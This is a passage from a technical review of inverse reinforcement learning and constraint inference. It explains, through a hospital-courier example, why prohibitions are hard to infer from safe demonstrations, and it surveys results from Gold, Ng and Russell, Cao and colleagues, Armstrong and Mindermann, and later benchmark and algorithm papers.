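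Their formula is exact only when each action has a certain outcome. In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021) extended the method to uncertain outcomes and tested it on a grid where each move had a 10% chance of going in the wrong direction. They report that, given 100 simulated demonstrations, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints by its fifth choice. They also report that its sixth choice missed constraints outside the area the demonstrations covered and wrongly selected one on that area's boundary, so the algorithm can have recovered only the constraints in the part of the grid where the demonstrators went.

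### Forbidding the unseen or permitting the unexplained

The factor $(1-p)^{-N}$ is never less than one, so a clean record can only raise the odds of a prohibition or leave them unchanged. A learner that may choose any set of constraints and maximizes the likelihood therefore forbids everything absent from the demonstrations, a trivial solution that Scobee and Sastry acknowledge. Similarly, McPherson and colleagues show that tightening a limit on risk never lowers the likelihood of the demonstrations unless it rules one out, so their algorithm picks the strictest limit consistent with all the demonstrations.

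The usual preference for a small constraint set counteracts this. In Liu and colleagues' version, the learner tries to maximise the probability of the undemonstrated courses it eliminates, minus a weight $\alpha$ times the size of the constraint set. A ban with $p = 0$ eliminates no probability and makes the set larger, so with any positive $\alpha$ the learner permits the act. A larger $\alpha$ also excludes bans that would explain only a little of the behaviour.

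The size of a constraint set depends on how the learner counts. Scobee and Sastry suggest counting single states, actions and features. By that count, a ban on moving up and left anywhere on the grid has size one, although it applies in 81 cells. A ban on entering a room that covers twelve cells has size twelve, or size one if the room already has a label. A learner may therefore accept or reject the same rule depending on which states, actions and features its designers defined.

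Another option is for the learner to consider only a library of plausible constraints. It then avoids wrongly inferring a ban on the canteen, but it cannot learn any rule that the library omits. Which default people adopt is a separate, empirical question.

### Why more demonstrations correct only one kind of error

If a learner forbids the canteen and a courier later eats there, the learner can see that the prohibition was wrong. But no lawful walk can show that it was wrong to permit the archive, because a courier who follows the full rulebook also follows the learner's shorter one.

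In 1967, E. Mark Gold used this asymmetry to prove a limit on language learning. In Gold's setting, a language is a set of permitted sentences. The learner sees only permitted sentences, one at a time, and guesses the language after each. It succeeds if it eventually settles on the right language. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a proof that applies directly to rulebooks.

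Suppose an archive has infinitely many numbered shelves. Rulebook 1 permits only shelf 1, rulebook 2 permits shelves 1 and 2, and so on. One more rulebook permits every shelf. An adversary shows the learner visits to shelf 1 until it settles on rulebook 1, then adds visits to shelf 2 until it settles on rulebook 2, and so on. If the learner keeps moving to the next rulebook forever, it sees every shelf in use but never settles on the rulebook that permits them all. If it ever concludes that all the shelves are permitted, the adversary stops adding new ones. The true rulebook then permits only the shelves already visited, and nothing the learner sees will reveal this. A learner that stays at rulebook $n$ while it sees visits to shelf $n+1$ is also wrong, so no method of guessing succeeds in every case.

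This impossibility does not apply directly to a hospital, which has a finite number of rooms. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, note that a learner can identify the right answer in any finite collection. It can do so by forbidding everything it has not yet seen, but only because Gold's setting guarantees that every permitted item eventually appears. Demonstrations give no such guarantee. If couriers never need the canteen during a delivery, a learner that forbids it will never be corrected, even though correction is possible in principle.

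A learner may be able to act lawfully without finding the exact rules. Kleinberg and Mullainathan show that an easier goal, producing new permitted sentences forever, is achievable for every countable collection of infinite languages. This is encouraging for an agent that can choose what to do. It helps less when the agent is told to fetch a file from the archive, because it must then decide whether that particular act is permitted.

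Checking another agent for violations is as hard as finding the rules. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) consider a detector that is given examples of correct statements and must eventually determine whether a language model ever produces anything incorrect. They prove this is possible for exactly those collections of languages that a learner could identify in Gold's setting. If the examples also include incorrect statements labelled as such, detection is possible for every countable collection.

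### When absence counts as evidence

Linguists have long replied to Gold's theorem by pointing to *indirect negative evidence*, the absence of certain forms from what a child hears. A child hears "I am hungry" and "he is hungry" thousands of times but never "he am hungry", and could reasonably conclude that the last is wrong. Regier and Gahl (2004) showed that a simple Bayesian learner sensitive to absences could acquire a piece of syntactic knowledge that other researchers had concluded must be innate.

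Johnson argues that the absence of a sentence from the examples can help a learner that has guessed too permissive a language, but cannot help it meet the standard in Gold's theorem, which requires success on every possible sequence of examples, including one arranged to mislead. Johnson also argues that this requirement and the lack of any time limit make the theorem a poor guide to how children learn. The same objection applies to couriers, because they do not plan their walks to mislead a learner.

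In *Another look at indirect negative evidence*, Clark and Lappin (2009) describe a learner who first infers from a sentence's absence that it is improbable, and then from its improbability that it is ungrammatical. The second step works only if the learner knows roughly how often the sentence would occur if it were grammatical. Without a lower bound on that frequency, a grammatical sentence could be so rare that its absence would not be evidence against it. They conclude that absence gives learners evidence only about sentences that would be common if they were grammatical.

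Their bound plays the same role as $p$ in $(1-p)^{-N}$. A learner can sometimes estimate it by comparison, as the child does with "he is". If couriers look into the chapel, the linen store and the canteen each on about one walk in twenty, then 59 walks on which they never look into the archive favour a rule against doing so by a factor of 20. This assumes that couriers would find the archive as inviting as the other rooms.

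Clark and Lappin also allow for ungrammatical sentences in what a child hears. Scobee and Sastry do not allow for mistakes by demonstrators, so a single violation rules out a constraint completely. Suppose couriers who know the rule against entering the archive still enter it on 1% of walks, while couriers without the rule would enter on 5%. A record of one entry in 100 walks would then be about 12 times as likely if the couriers knew the rule. If the two rates were equal, the record would not help show whether they knew it.

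The blog post *Indirect negative evidence* (2016) reports the linguist Charles Yang's view that indirect negative evidence does little to explain how children learn grammar. It also recalls Elan Dresher's observation that few grammars permit everything another grammar permits and more. When neither grammar permits everything the other does, ordinary correct sentences can refute either one. Prohibitions are different because deleting one from a rulebook always leaves a rulebook that permits everything the original did. To learn that the prohibition exists, the learner therefore has to rely on what demonstrators don't do.

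## Proofs about inferring rewards instead of constraints

So far, we have assumed that the learner is given the courier's reward. In many tasks, though, nobody can write the reward down, so the learner has to infer it from the same demonstrations as the rules. The usual approach treats a prohibition as a large penalty, so entering the archive earns a very low reward. The learner then has to infer only a reward function, but this includes inferring the size of the penalty.

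### A room worth 0 or −1,000

Suppose a courier chooses on every trip between delivering a sample, which is worth 1, and entering the archive, which is worth an unknown amount $v$. The courier always delivers the sample. This behaviour fits every value of $v$ up to 1, including 0, which would make entering the archive pointless but harmless, and −1,000.

If a new task puts a reward of 5 inside the archive, entering is worth $5 + v$. A learner that settled on $v = 0$ calculates a value of 5 and goes in, while one that settled on $v = -1{,}000$ calculates −995 and stays out.

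If the demonstrator faces the new task and still delivers the sample, the learner can conclude that $v$ is at most −4. In general, turning down a reward of $b$ shows that $v$ is at most $1 - b$, so a refusal gives only an upper limit on $v$. To find out whether the penalty is larger than 1,000, someone would have to offer the courier more than 1,001, and no finite series of refusals can prove that the courier would stay out whatever the reward.

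Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the reward functions that fit an ideal demonstrator. Write $R$ for a list of rewards, one for each state, and $P_a$ for the table of probabilities of moving between states when the demonstrator takes action $a$. $P_\pi$ is the same table for the demonstrator's actual policy. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action $a$,

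$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \;\ge\; 0.$$

The product $(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$ lists the demonstrator's expected total discounted reward from each state. Each line of the inequality therefore requires the demonstrator's action to lead somewhere at least as good as the alternative.

Setting every reward to zero satisfies all these inequalities, since every policy then earns the same total reward. The inequalities also still hold if we take a reward function that satisfies them and subtract any amount from the reward of a room that the demonstrator's policy never leads into, because this can only make the alternatives worse. So the data don't limit how bad an avoided room might be.

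Ng and Russell suggest choosing the reward function under which the demonstrated actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin. To keep the rewards small, the standard version also subtracts a weight $w$ times their size. In the archive example, with delivery fixed at 1, the learner would maximize $(1 - v) - w|v|$. The best $v$ is the most negative value the engineers allow if $w$ is below 1, and zero if $w$ is above 1. The weight therefore sets a default for the archive that the courier's behaviour does not affect.

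### What noisy choices add

The inequalities become equations if the demonstrator sometimes chooses badly in a known way. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies a demonstrator who takes each action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q}$, where $Q$ is the total reward to expect after that action. This model is related to the maximum-entropy model but describes choices one step at a time. How often the demonstrator takes each of two actions shows how much better one is than the other, not only which is better.

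They prove that the reward functions that produce a policy $\pi$ are exactly those of the form

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + \Phi(s) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\Phi(s')\big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state and $\Phi$ can assign any number to each state. Counting unknowns shows why some freedom remains. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ rewards to find. The probabilities in each state add up to one, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers, which leaves $n$ undetermined.

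Adding $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')]$ to a reward function is called *potential shaping*. It doesn't change behaviour. Each step subtracts the discounted expected value of $\Phi$ at the next state, and the following step adds it back on average, so every policy's expected return from a given starting state changes by the same amount, $\Phi$ of that state.

Shaping can move a penalty from one act to another. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the true reward charges the courier 1,000 for entering the archive. Setting $\Phi$ to −1,111 in the archive and zero elsewhere gives a second reward function:

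| Act | True reward | Reward after shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the archive | −1,000 | 0 |
| Standing still inside | 0 | −111 |
| Leaving | 0 | −1,111 |

Under both rewards, the total penalty for a visit is 1,000 once the learner discounts the later penalties, whether the courier leaves immediately or stays forever. No record of this courier in this building can distinguish the two rewards. Suppose the hospital then installs a moving walkway that carries anyone who stands still in the archive back to the corridor. The penalty for a visit is still 1,000 under the true reward, but under the shaped reward it is only 111, received one step later and so discounted to 100. A learner with the shaped reward would enter the archive to collect a prize of 500.

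Cao and colleagues also prove that a second demonstrator with the same reward can remove this freedom. If the two have different discount factors, or work in environments with different transition probabilities, the learner can usually identify the reward up to a constant added everywhere, which affects no choice. The exact condition is that a certain system of linear equations has no unwanted solutions, which holds when the actions differ enough in where they lead. A more impatient courier, for example, would mind a charge for entering more than a charge for leaving. The reward remains unidentifiable, though, for states that the demonstrator cannot reach, such as the stairwell door during an alarm.

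### Why the theorem seldom helps with prohibitions

The theorem assumes that the learner knows exactly how often the demonstrator takes every action, including bad ones. Large penalties make the frequencies of bad actions too small to measure. The table gives the frequencies for the choice between delivering a sample and entering the archive, when $\beta = 10$. Researchers often use the temperature, $1/\beta$, instead, which is 0.1 here.

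| Worth of the archive, $v$ | Shortfall compared with delivering | How often the courier enters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Once in 22,000 choices |
| −1 | 2 | Once in 485 million |
| −2 | 3 | Once in 11 trillion |
| −1,000 | 1,001 | About once in $10^{4347}$ |

The learner would need about 1.5 billion choices without an entry to favour −1,000 over −1 by even a factor of 20. Even at $\beta = 1$, choices with a shortfall of 10 are as rare as choices with a shortfall of 1 are here.

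If a courier strictly obeys a rule, the frequency of violations is exactly zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and Cao and colleagues' theorem excludes this case by requiring every action to have a positive probability. In a real record, the archive and the canteen may both have a frequency of zero, so a learner that put the observed frequencies into the formula would assign minus infinity to both.

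When the reward is unknown, the fact that couriers never visit the archive is also weaker evidence of a prohibition, because the learner can instead suppose that going there has little reward for them.

### When a limit hides what the demonstrator wants

Rules that do affect behaviour cause a different difficulty. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that already knows the constraints and infers only the reward. In their simplest example, a demonstrator has two options, worth 0 and 2, and may choose the better one at most three-quarters of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the demonstrator would choose it 88% of the time without the limit, but chooses it exactly 75% of the time with the limit.

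A learner that ignores the 75% limit will conclude that the better option is worth only 1.1 more than the other, since that difference would lead a demonstrator to choose it 75% of the time without any rule. If the learner knows the limit, it can conclude only that the difference is *at least* 1.1, because a demonstrator who wanted the better option a thousand times as much would also stop at 75%.

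Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this happens in general. When a demonstrator is right at a constraint's limit, the learner can add any positive multiple of that constraint's cost to a reward function that fits the demonstrations, and the result will still fit. Similarly, if a speed limit slows the porter down, the learner can't tell how fast the porter would like to go.

They also prove that a learned reward gives the right behaviour under all slightly different transition probabilities and all possible limits only if the learner has identified it up to a constant. Identifying it only up to potential shaping is therefore not enough, as in the walkway example. With more than one state and no restriction on the possible reward functions, demonstrations from one environment can never identify the reward this precisely.

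Their remedy is to restrict the reward functions in advance. They tested this on a grid of 36 cells, with two cells worth 0.5 each and limits on how often the agent could visit two rectangles. They gave the learner the demonstrator's exact visiting frequencies, then lifted the limits. A learner that knew about the rectangles and considered rewards only on the 20 border cells did almost perfectly. With rewards possible on all 36 cells, it fell short of the best result by 0.0017. Learners that ignored the rectangles fell short by 0.29 and 0.59, because they had distorted the rewards to explain the detours. Restricting rewards to the border cells worked because the true rewards were there, and the learner had to be told that.

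### Ambiguity that matters and ambiguity that doesn't

Whether an unidentifiable reward is a problem depends on how it will be used. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) explain that the inferred reward must match the demonstrator's real aims if engineers want to know what the demonstrator cares about, but if they want a program that imitates the demonstrator, the reward only has to help with the imitation. Skalse and Abate expect that nobody will fully remove the ambiguity, except perhaps in very narrow domains, so they study how much ambiguity is acceptable for each use.

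In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) consider every reward function that fits the data. They find the worst loss each possible decision could cause under any of these functions, then choose the decision whose worst loss is smallest. They call that loss the *uninformativeness* of the data for the intended use.

In the archive example, suppose the learner knows only that $v$ lies between −1,000 and 1, and must either enter or stay out. For the original task, delivering the sample is best for every possible $v$, so the uninformativeness is zero. With a reward of 5 inside, entering could be worse than staying out by 996, if $v$ is −1,000. Staying out could be worse than entering by at most 5, if $v$ is 1. The uninformativeness therefore rises to 5, although the recordings are the same.

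The cautious learner correctly stays out of the archive. But the courier never entered the canteen either, so the same calculation keeps the learner out of the canteen. Choosing for the worst case therefore acts as a default rule that forbids whatever the demonstrations don't settle. The strength of that rule depends on the largest penalty the engineers thought possible.

### Letting the learner choose the environment

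A more direct way to reduce the ambiguity is to watch the demonstrator in other environments. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) let the learner design those environments. They prove that, for an ideal demonstrator whose reward depends only on the state, well-chosen environments can remove all ambiguity except about the reward's scale and any constant added to it, neither of which affects behaviour in any environment.

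The learner first finds the best and worst states by having the demonstrator choose between pairs of states. Then, for every other state, it offers a choice between staying there and taking a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best one otherwise. The learner raises $\alpha$ if the demonstrator takes the gamble and lowers it if not. The value of $\alpha$ at which the demonstrator is indifferent determines how that state compares with the two extremes. Because one environment can contain gambles for all the states, the number of experiments grows only as $\log(d/\varepsilon)$ for $d$ states and a permitted error of $\varepsilon$.

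If delivery is worth 1, an ordinary corridor 0 and the archive −1,000, the courier will be indifferent when the gamble carries a 1 in 1,001 chance of ending in the archive. The learner can reach that scale by halving the range about ten times. This would reveal the archive penalty precisely, because the learner has given the courier a reason to risk entering.

But the method has trouble with an absolute prohibition. A courier who refuses any chance of entering the archive will turn down every gamble, so the search pushes $\alpha$ towards zero without finding a point of indifference. Even a finite penalty of 1,000 squeezes the other rewards together. On Amin and Singh's scale from 0 to 1, the archive gets 0, the corridor 0.999 and delivery 1. A learner that tolerates errors of 0.01 could learn to avoid the archive but couldn't distinguish delivering a sample from standing in a corridor.

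Few experimenters can change a setting such as a hospital at will, so Amin and Singh also study a learner that has a fixed set of environments and picks whichever one should eliminate the most reward functions. They prove that this greedy choice needs more experiments than the best possible plan by only a logarithmic factor. They tested it on a ten-by-ten grid where the learner could add walls. One cell was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze had an average error above 5. The test contained no penalties, so it didn't measure how well the learner could find a forbidden cell.

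Adding walls would help the learner test some of the courier's rules. Blocking the outer corridor would make the ward more tempting and show how much delay the courier would accept to stay out of it. But the archive has only one door, so no arrangement of walls can make it a shortcut, and a learner that can only add walls can't test the archive rule.

### Rules and mistakes

All these results assume that the learner knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the learner has to infer this too. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the person's biases and errors. They generously assume that the learner knows the resulting policy, $p(R)$,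 perfectly.

They prove that for every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns the observed policy whatever reward it receives. So the courier's detour may come from a sensible person obeying a rule, from someone who wants nothing and walks that way regardless, or from someone who wants to visit the ward and always does the opposite of what would get them there.

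This undermines the evidence even for the ward rule, which earlier proofs could handle. Two lost minutes are evidence of a rule only if the courier would not have lost them by mistake. The ambiguity between a rule and a mistake can remain however many environments the learner tries, unlike the ambiguity that Amin and Singh remove.

Preferring simple explanations does not help either, if simplicity means the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any planner and reward that explain a policy are enough to generate it, so together they cannot be much simpler than the policy. The absurd explanations can be constructed from the policy with a few extra lines of code, so they are hardly more complex than it is and are among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner in any sensible pair also gives a pair of about the same length with exactly opposite values.

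Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that this part of the argument is only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest code. Their claim is about reasonable languages, which have no settled definition. They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, assumptions about values or rationality that observation cannot supply. People seem to share some of these, since they often agree about when someone else is acting irrationally.

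Critics have replied that the same argument would apply to dividing the history of the universe into physical laws and initial conditions, yet physicists use simplicity to find laws. This shows that the difficulty isn't special to human values, but it doesn't give the learner a way to choose the right pair. Another reply is that people may have no reward function in their heads, in which case there is no right pair to find.

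A partial model of human error may still be useful. Skalse and Abate describe a 2021 study by Chan and others, which found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that better models reduce these errors. They also report that Shah and others tried in 2019 to learn the model of behaviour from data in a separate step, and ran into serious practical difficulties.

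To obey a prohibition on entering the ward, a learner needs to know only that the courier would always avoid it, which is a fact about the policy. It doesn't need to know whether the courier acts from duty, dislike or confusion. The reason matters when the learner tries to do better than the courier, because it must then decide whether the detour follows a rule or is an inefficiency to remove.

### A penalty or a constraint in a new setting

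In practice, engineers often know the task's reward and want to learn only the prohibitions. They can then learn either a constraint or a correction to add to the known reward. Algorithms that learn constraints usually run three nested searches: one for a cost function $c$, one for a multiplier $\lambda$ that weights the cost, and one for the policy that maximizes reward minus $\lambda c$. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) point out in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the first two searches overlap, because doubling $c$ and halving $\lambda$ leaves $\lambda c$ unchanged. If the learner can multiply any cost function by any positive number, it can drop $\lambda$ and search for a single correction, which is ordinary inverse reinforcement learning.

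Hugessen and colleagues compared the two approaches on five simulated robots, most of which had to stay on one side of a line. The basic reward correction led to fewer violations than a standard constraint learner on most summary measures. A version with three stabilizing techniques also earned more reward before its first violation. Results varied considerably between runs, and the two approaches used different algorithms to train the robots, so they do not conclude that the simpler method is always better. They tested each robot only in the setting where it had learned.

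*Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the approaches in new settings. Its bound on the data required is smaller for the reward correction by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 when $\gamma = 0.9$. But the paper also proves that a correction can fail to keep the agent safe in a new setting, as the penalty did in Liu and colleagues' example of two routes. This happens when the change of setting raises the value of the forbidden action, relative to the permitted ones, by more than the margin the penalty had created.

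They then tested both approaches in four grid worlds. In the new settings, the agents' movements were less reliable and the reward at the goal rose from 1 to between 2 and 15. Agents with learned reward corrections entered forbidden cells, while agents with learned constraints came to avoid those cells and matched the demonstrator's reward.

Hugessen and colleagues had argued that nothing is lost in transfer, because engineers can impose the learned correction as a constraint in the new task, with a new multiplier. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' result, which concerns a correction that keeps its original size. But a correction can penalize any act the demonstrator avoided and still fit the demonstrations, so turning every penalty into a ban could close the canteen.

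Yue and colleagues prove the safety guarantee for constraints only for strict prohibitions, and only for acts that would have increased the demonstrator's reward in the original setting and would also do so in the new one. The guarantee doesn't hold for softer limits, because an agent may accept some cost if it makes up for it elsewhere. It covers the ward if the new building also has a short cut through it, but not the archive, because entering the archive would have gained the courier nothing on any recorded walk. When a later errand involves a file in the archive, a constraint learner that follows the usual convention gives the archive a cost of zero and goes in. A reward learner may go in or stay out, depending on which of the many values that fit the demonstrations it happened to choose.

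## Experiments with algorithms that learn constraints from safe behaviour

In a proof, researchers can compare a demonstration with every other course the demonstrator might have taken. A four-legged robot whose state takes 27 numbers to describe has far too many possible courses for a program to check them all. Researchers instead train an agent to earn as much reward as it can, and compare its behaviour with the demonstrator's to find out what the demonstrator passed up.

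### The training loop

Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021), in *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, turned Scobee and Sastry's likelihood into a training procedure for such robots. Their learner has a simulator, the task's reward and a set of demonstrations. It also has a neural network that gives each action in each state a score $\zeta(s,a)$ between 0, for forbidden, and 1, for permitted. It then repeats these steps:

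1. Train a policy to maximize the reward while avoiding actions with low scores.
2. Record the courses that this policy takes.
3. Adjust the network so that scores rise along the demonstrated courses and fall along the policy's own.
4. Go back to step 1, unless the policy now behaves like the demonstrator.

With $N$ demonstrations $\tau_i$ and $M$ courses $\hat\tau_j$ from the policy, step 3 moves the network in the direction

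$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla \log \zeta(\tau_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \nabla \log \zeta(\hat\tau_j),$$

where $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the scores along a course. The two terms cancel wherever the demonstrator and the policy go equally often. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes this step as training a classifier to tell the policy's states from the demonstrator's.

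In the hospital, the first policy goes through the ward because nothing is forbidden yet. The courier never goes through the ward, so the ward's score falls. The next policy takes the outer corridor, as the courier does, and the loop stops. The training data never included the archive because neither the courier nor the policies entered it.

The loop therefore proposes only violations that pay, and a policy trained for reward has no reason to enter the archive.

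The network still gives the archive a score, but that score depends on how the network extrapolates from other places. Anwar and colleagues add a term that pushes scores towards 1, so that the learner forbids as little as possible. They compute this term only on the demonstrated courses and the policy's own, so it doesn't directly affect the archive's score either.

Randomness complicates this, because many training methods give a policy a bonus for keeping its choices varied. A policy with this bonus sometimes visits the archive and the canteen. The courier visits neither, so step 3 lowers both scores. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* that such a policy has some chance of reaching every reachable state, which gives the learner an incentive to forbid everything the demonstrator never visited.

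### Pooling demonstrations from many tasks

Kim and colleagues try to prevent these false bans by running the loop on many tasks at once. Each task has its own reward and policy, but all the policies must satisfy one shared constraint. If some demonstrations are lunch errands, they show that the canteen is permitted. More tasks can also reveal more prohibitions, because an act that is pointless in one task may increase the reward in another.

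They tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze of 100 cells, 36 of them walls. The robot could walk through the walls, but the demonstrators avoided doing so. There were ten tasks, each with a different goal cell in the rightmost column. Kim and colleagues print the resulting maps cell by cell, so it is possible to count the errors:

| How the learner used the demonstrations | Open cells wrongly forbidden (of 64) | Wall cells missed (of 36) |
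|---|---|---|
| One task only | 15 | 0 |
| Ten separate learners, averaged | 16 | 0 |
| Ten separate learners, forbidding whatever any of them forbids | 33 | 0 |
| One learner, all ten tasks pooled | 0 | 0 |

The constraint learned from one task covered seven of the ten goals, so a robot that obeyed it could not have reached those seven. Combining ten separately learned constraints did not help, because each contained its own false bans. Pooling the demonstrations before learning removed all the false bans.

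This is good evidence that pooling stops a learner from forbidding harmless places. But the learner with one task had already found every wall, so the result is not evidence that pooling finds prohibitions that a single task leaves untested.

Kim and colleagues also find that, to identify a constraint exactly, a learner needs as many distinct demonstrated policies as there are state-action pairs, and each demonstrator must have been able to get more reward by breaking the constraint. A grid of 100 cells with five actions would need 500 such policies. The researchers consider exact recovery too strong a goal, since a learner can act safely without it if its tasks give it reason to visit only some states.

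### Demonstrators who want different things

To pool tasks in this way, the learner must know the reward for each one. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. Its algorithm receives an unlabelled mixture of recordings from demonstrators who have different preferences but obey the same prohibitions. It sorts the recordings into groups and estimates the reward for each group. Then, like Scobee and Sastry's algorithm, it forbids unvisited states one at a time, each time choosing the state whose prohibition makes the whole set of recordings most probable.

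In their test, some demonstrators liked to cross grass and others liked to cross rock, but none could enter water. From ten recordings of each group, the algorithm correctly inferred that water was forbidden. It also classified as forbidden several dry tiles that no demonstrator had visited.

Over 50 repetitions, the algorithm found 95.5% of the forbidden tiles on average, and 87% of the tiles it marked as forbidden actually were. A version that assumed all the demonstrators had the same tastes did almost as well, with 93.5% and 86%. Shah and colleagues report a much larger advantage over two older algorithms, which had errors of 0.25 and 0.36, compared with 0.027 for their own. The single-taste version had about the same error as theirs (0.0267), so separating the demonstrators' aims probably explains little of that advantage.

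The algorithm accepts a ban only if the ban raises the average log-likelihood of a recording by more than a threshold. Shah and colleagues call setting this threshold arguably the most critical step. Of the four values they tried, the highest, 2, gave the fewest false bans. But for a single type of demonstrator, a ban passes a threshold of 2 only if more than 86% of courses would break it if it were not in force. A threshold of 0.05 lowers this figure to about 5%, but the algorithm then accepts more false bans.

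Demonstrators with varied aims could help, because a ban on a tile far from a demonstrator's route hardly changes the likelihood of the demonstration. Someone who likes rock has a reason to cross tiles that someone who likes grass would ignore, so demonstrations from both test more of the map, although a pond far from both the grass and the rock stays untested.

### Benchmarks with tempting rules

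*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first common set of tests for these algorithms, including five simulated robot tasks. In four of them, the rule limits how far the robot may go in one direction, and the designers put the limit on the side where the robot can move more easily. Since the reward depends on distance moved, a robot seeking reward is likely to cross the limit. In the fifth, the reward is higher when a pendulum is on the left, and the rule forbids going too far left.

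This was a sensible way to test whether the training loop works at all. It also meant that an agent could earn more reward by breaking any of the rules in these robot tasks. The benchmark's two main measures are how often the learned policy breaks a rule and how much reward it collects before first doing so.

Zhang and colleagues, whose 2026 theorem confines a violation to a short window, tested their algorithm on recordings from two of these robots. They specified that the rule was a line the robot must not go back past, and the algorithm estimated the line's position from a single demonstration. The true position was −3 for both robots. The algorithm estimated −2.98 for the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and −2.05 for the four-legged ant, whose demonstrations fitted the optimality equations less well. ICSDICE, a 2024 algorithm that also learns from recordings that may contain violations,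 estimated −1.23 for the half-cheetah and −3.99 for the ant, which would have let the ant go almost one unit past the true line.

When the form of the rule is unknown, Zhang and colleagues' main method generates examples of violations. It copies a stretch of 24 recorded steps 64 times and adds random noise to the actions in each copy. A model of the robot's movements, learned from the demonstrations, predicts where each copy would lead. The algorithm keeps the copies that would earn more reward than the recorded actions, counting an estimate of later reward, and trains the constraint network to treat them as forbidden.

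They checked these examples against the true rules, which the algorithm never saw. In each of five robot tasks, at least 92% of the copies it kept contained a real violation. For the half-cheetah, none of the copies broke the rule on the first step, but 83% were breaking it by the last.

They then trained robots to obey the learned constraints and counted violations in runs of 1,000 steps:

| Robot | Rule | Violating steps, ICSDICE | Violating steps, Zhang and colleagues |
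|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Combined speed of four joints at most 1 | 82.3 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot joint bent by at most 0.3 | 110.6 | 17.6 |
| Half-cheetah | Do not go back past −3 | 83.0 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 74.3 |

The constraint learner used only safe demonstrations. But to train the robots afterwards, Zhang and colleagues also used 200,000 steps of mixed behaviour that included violations, after removing the steps that the learned constraint rejected.

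Their method combines the made-up violations with the optimality equations for the demonstrations, and it needs both. With the made-up violations alone, the network rejected every step in the mixed data, although 26% to 77% of those steps were lawful, depending on the task. With the equations alone, it accepted too many steps in four of the five tasks. The combined method came closest to accepting the right share of steps, but in all five tasks it still accepted fewer than the true rule allows.

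This search misses the same prohibitions as the training loop, because the algorithm discards any copy that does not earn more. It also searches only near the demonstrations. Random changes to 24 steps can reveal that a robot would gain by running faster, but they are unlikely to produce a whole new route like the one through the isolation ward.

### Permitting only mixtures of demonstrated behaviour

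*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents CoCoRL, an algorithm that treats behaviour as safe only if it is a mixture of behaviours that demonstrators have shown. It does not search for violations, and it works even when the demonstrators' goals are unknown or they acted inefficiently, as long as they kept to the rules.

Suppose the rules limit how much of the time a driver may speed and how much of the time they may follow too closely. Anna does neither. Ben speeds 20% of the time and never follows too closely, while Chloe follows too closely 20% of the time and never speeds. On a graph with speeding on one axis and close following on the other, the three drivers are the corners of a triangle. The triangle is their *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band stretched around the points would take.

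A driver who behaves like Ben on half of all trips and like Chloe on the other half speeds 10% of the time and follows too closely 10% of the time. This point is on the edge of the triangle. Each rule limits an average, so a mixture of drivers who each stay within the limit also stays within it. CoCoRL can therefore permit everything in the triangle without knowing the limits.

A new driver who does each of these things 15% of the time falls outside the triangle, so CoCoRL rejects this behaviour. That is a mistake if the true limit is 20% for each. But Anna, Ben and Chloe would also be within the rules if the limit were 20% for the two *combined*, and the new driver would break that limit. Lindner and colleagues prove that any behaviour outside the hull breaks some set of rules consistent with the demonstrations, so no algorithm can safely permit more without further assumptions.

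However, CoCoRL can need many demonstrators before it permits everything lawful. With separate 20% limits on two behaviours, it needs a fourth driver who does both 20% of the time. With ten behaviours, each with its own limit, it would need 1,024 demonstrators, one for every corner of a ten-dimensional box. Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to replaying earlier behaviour may do extremely badly on a new task.

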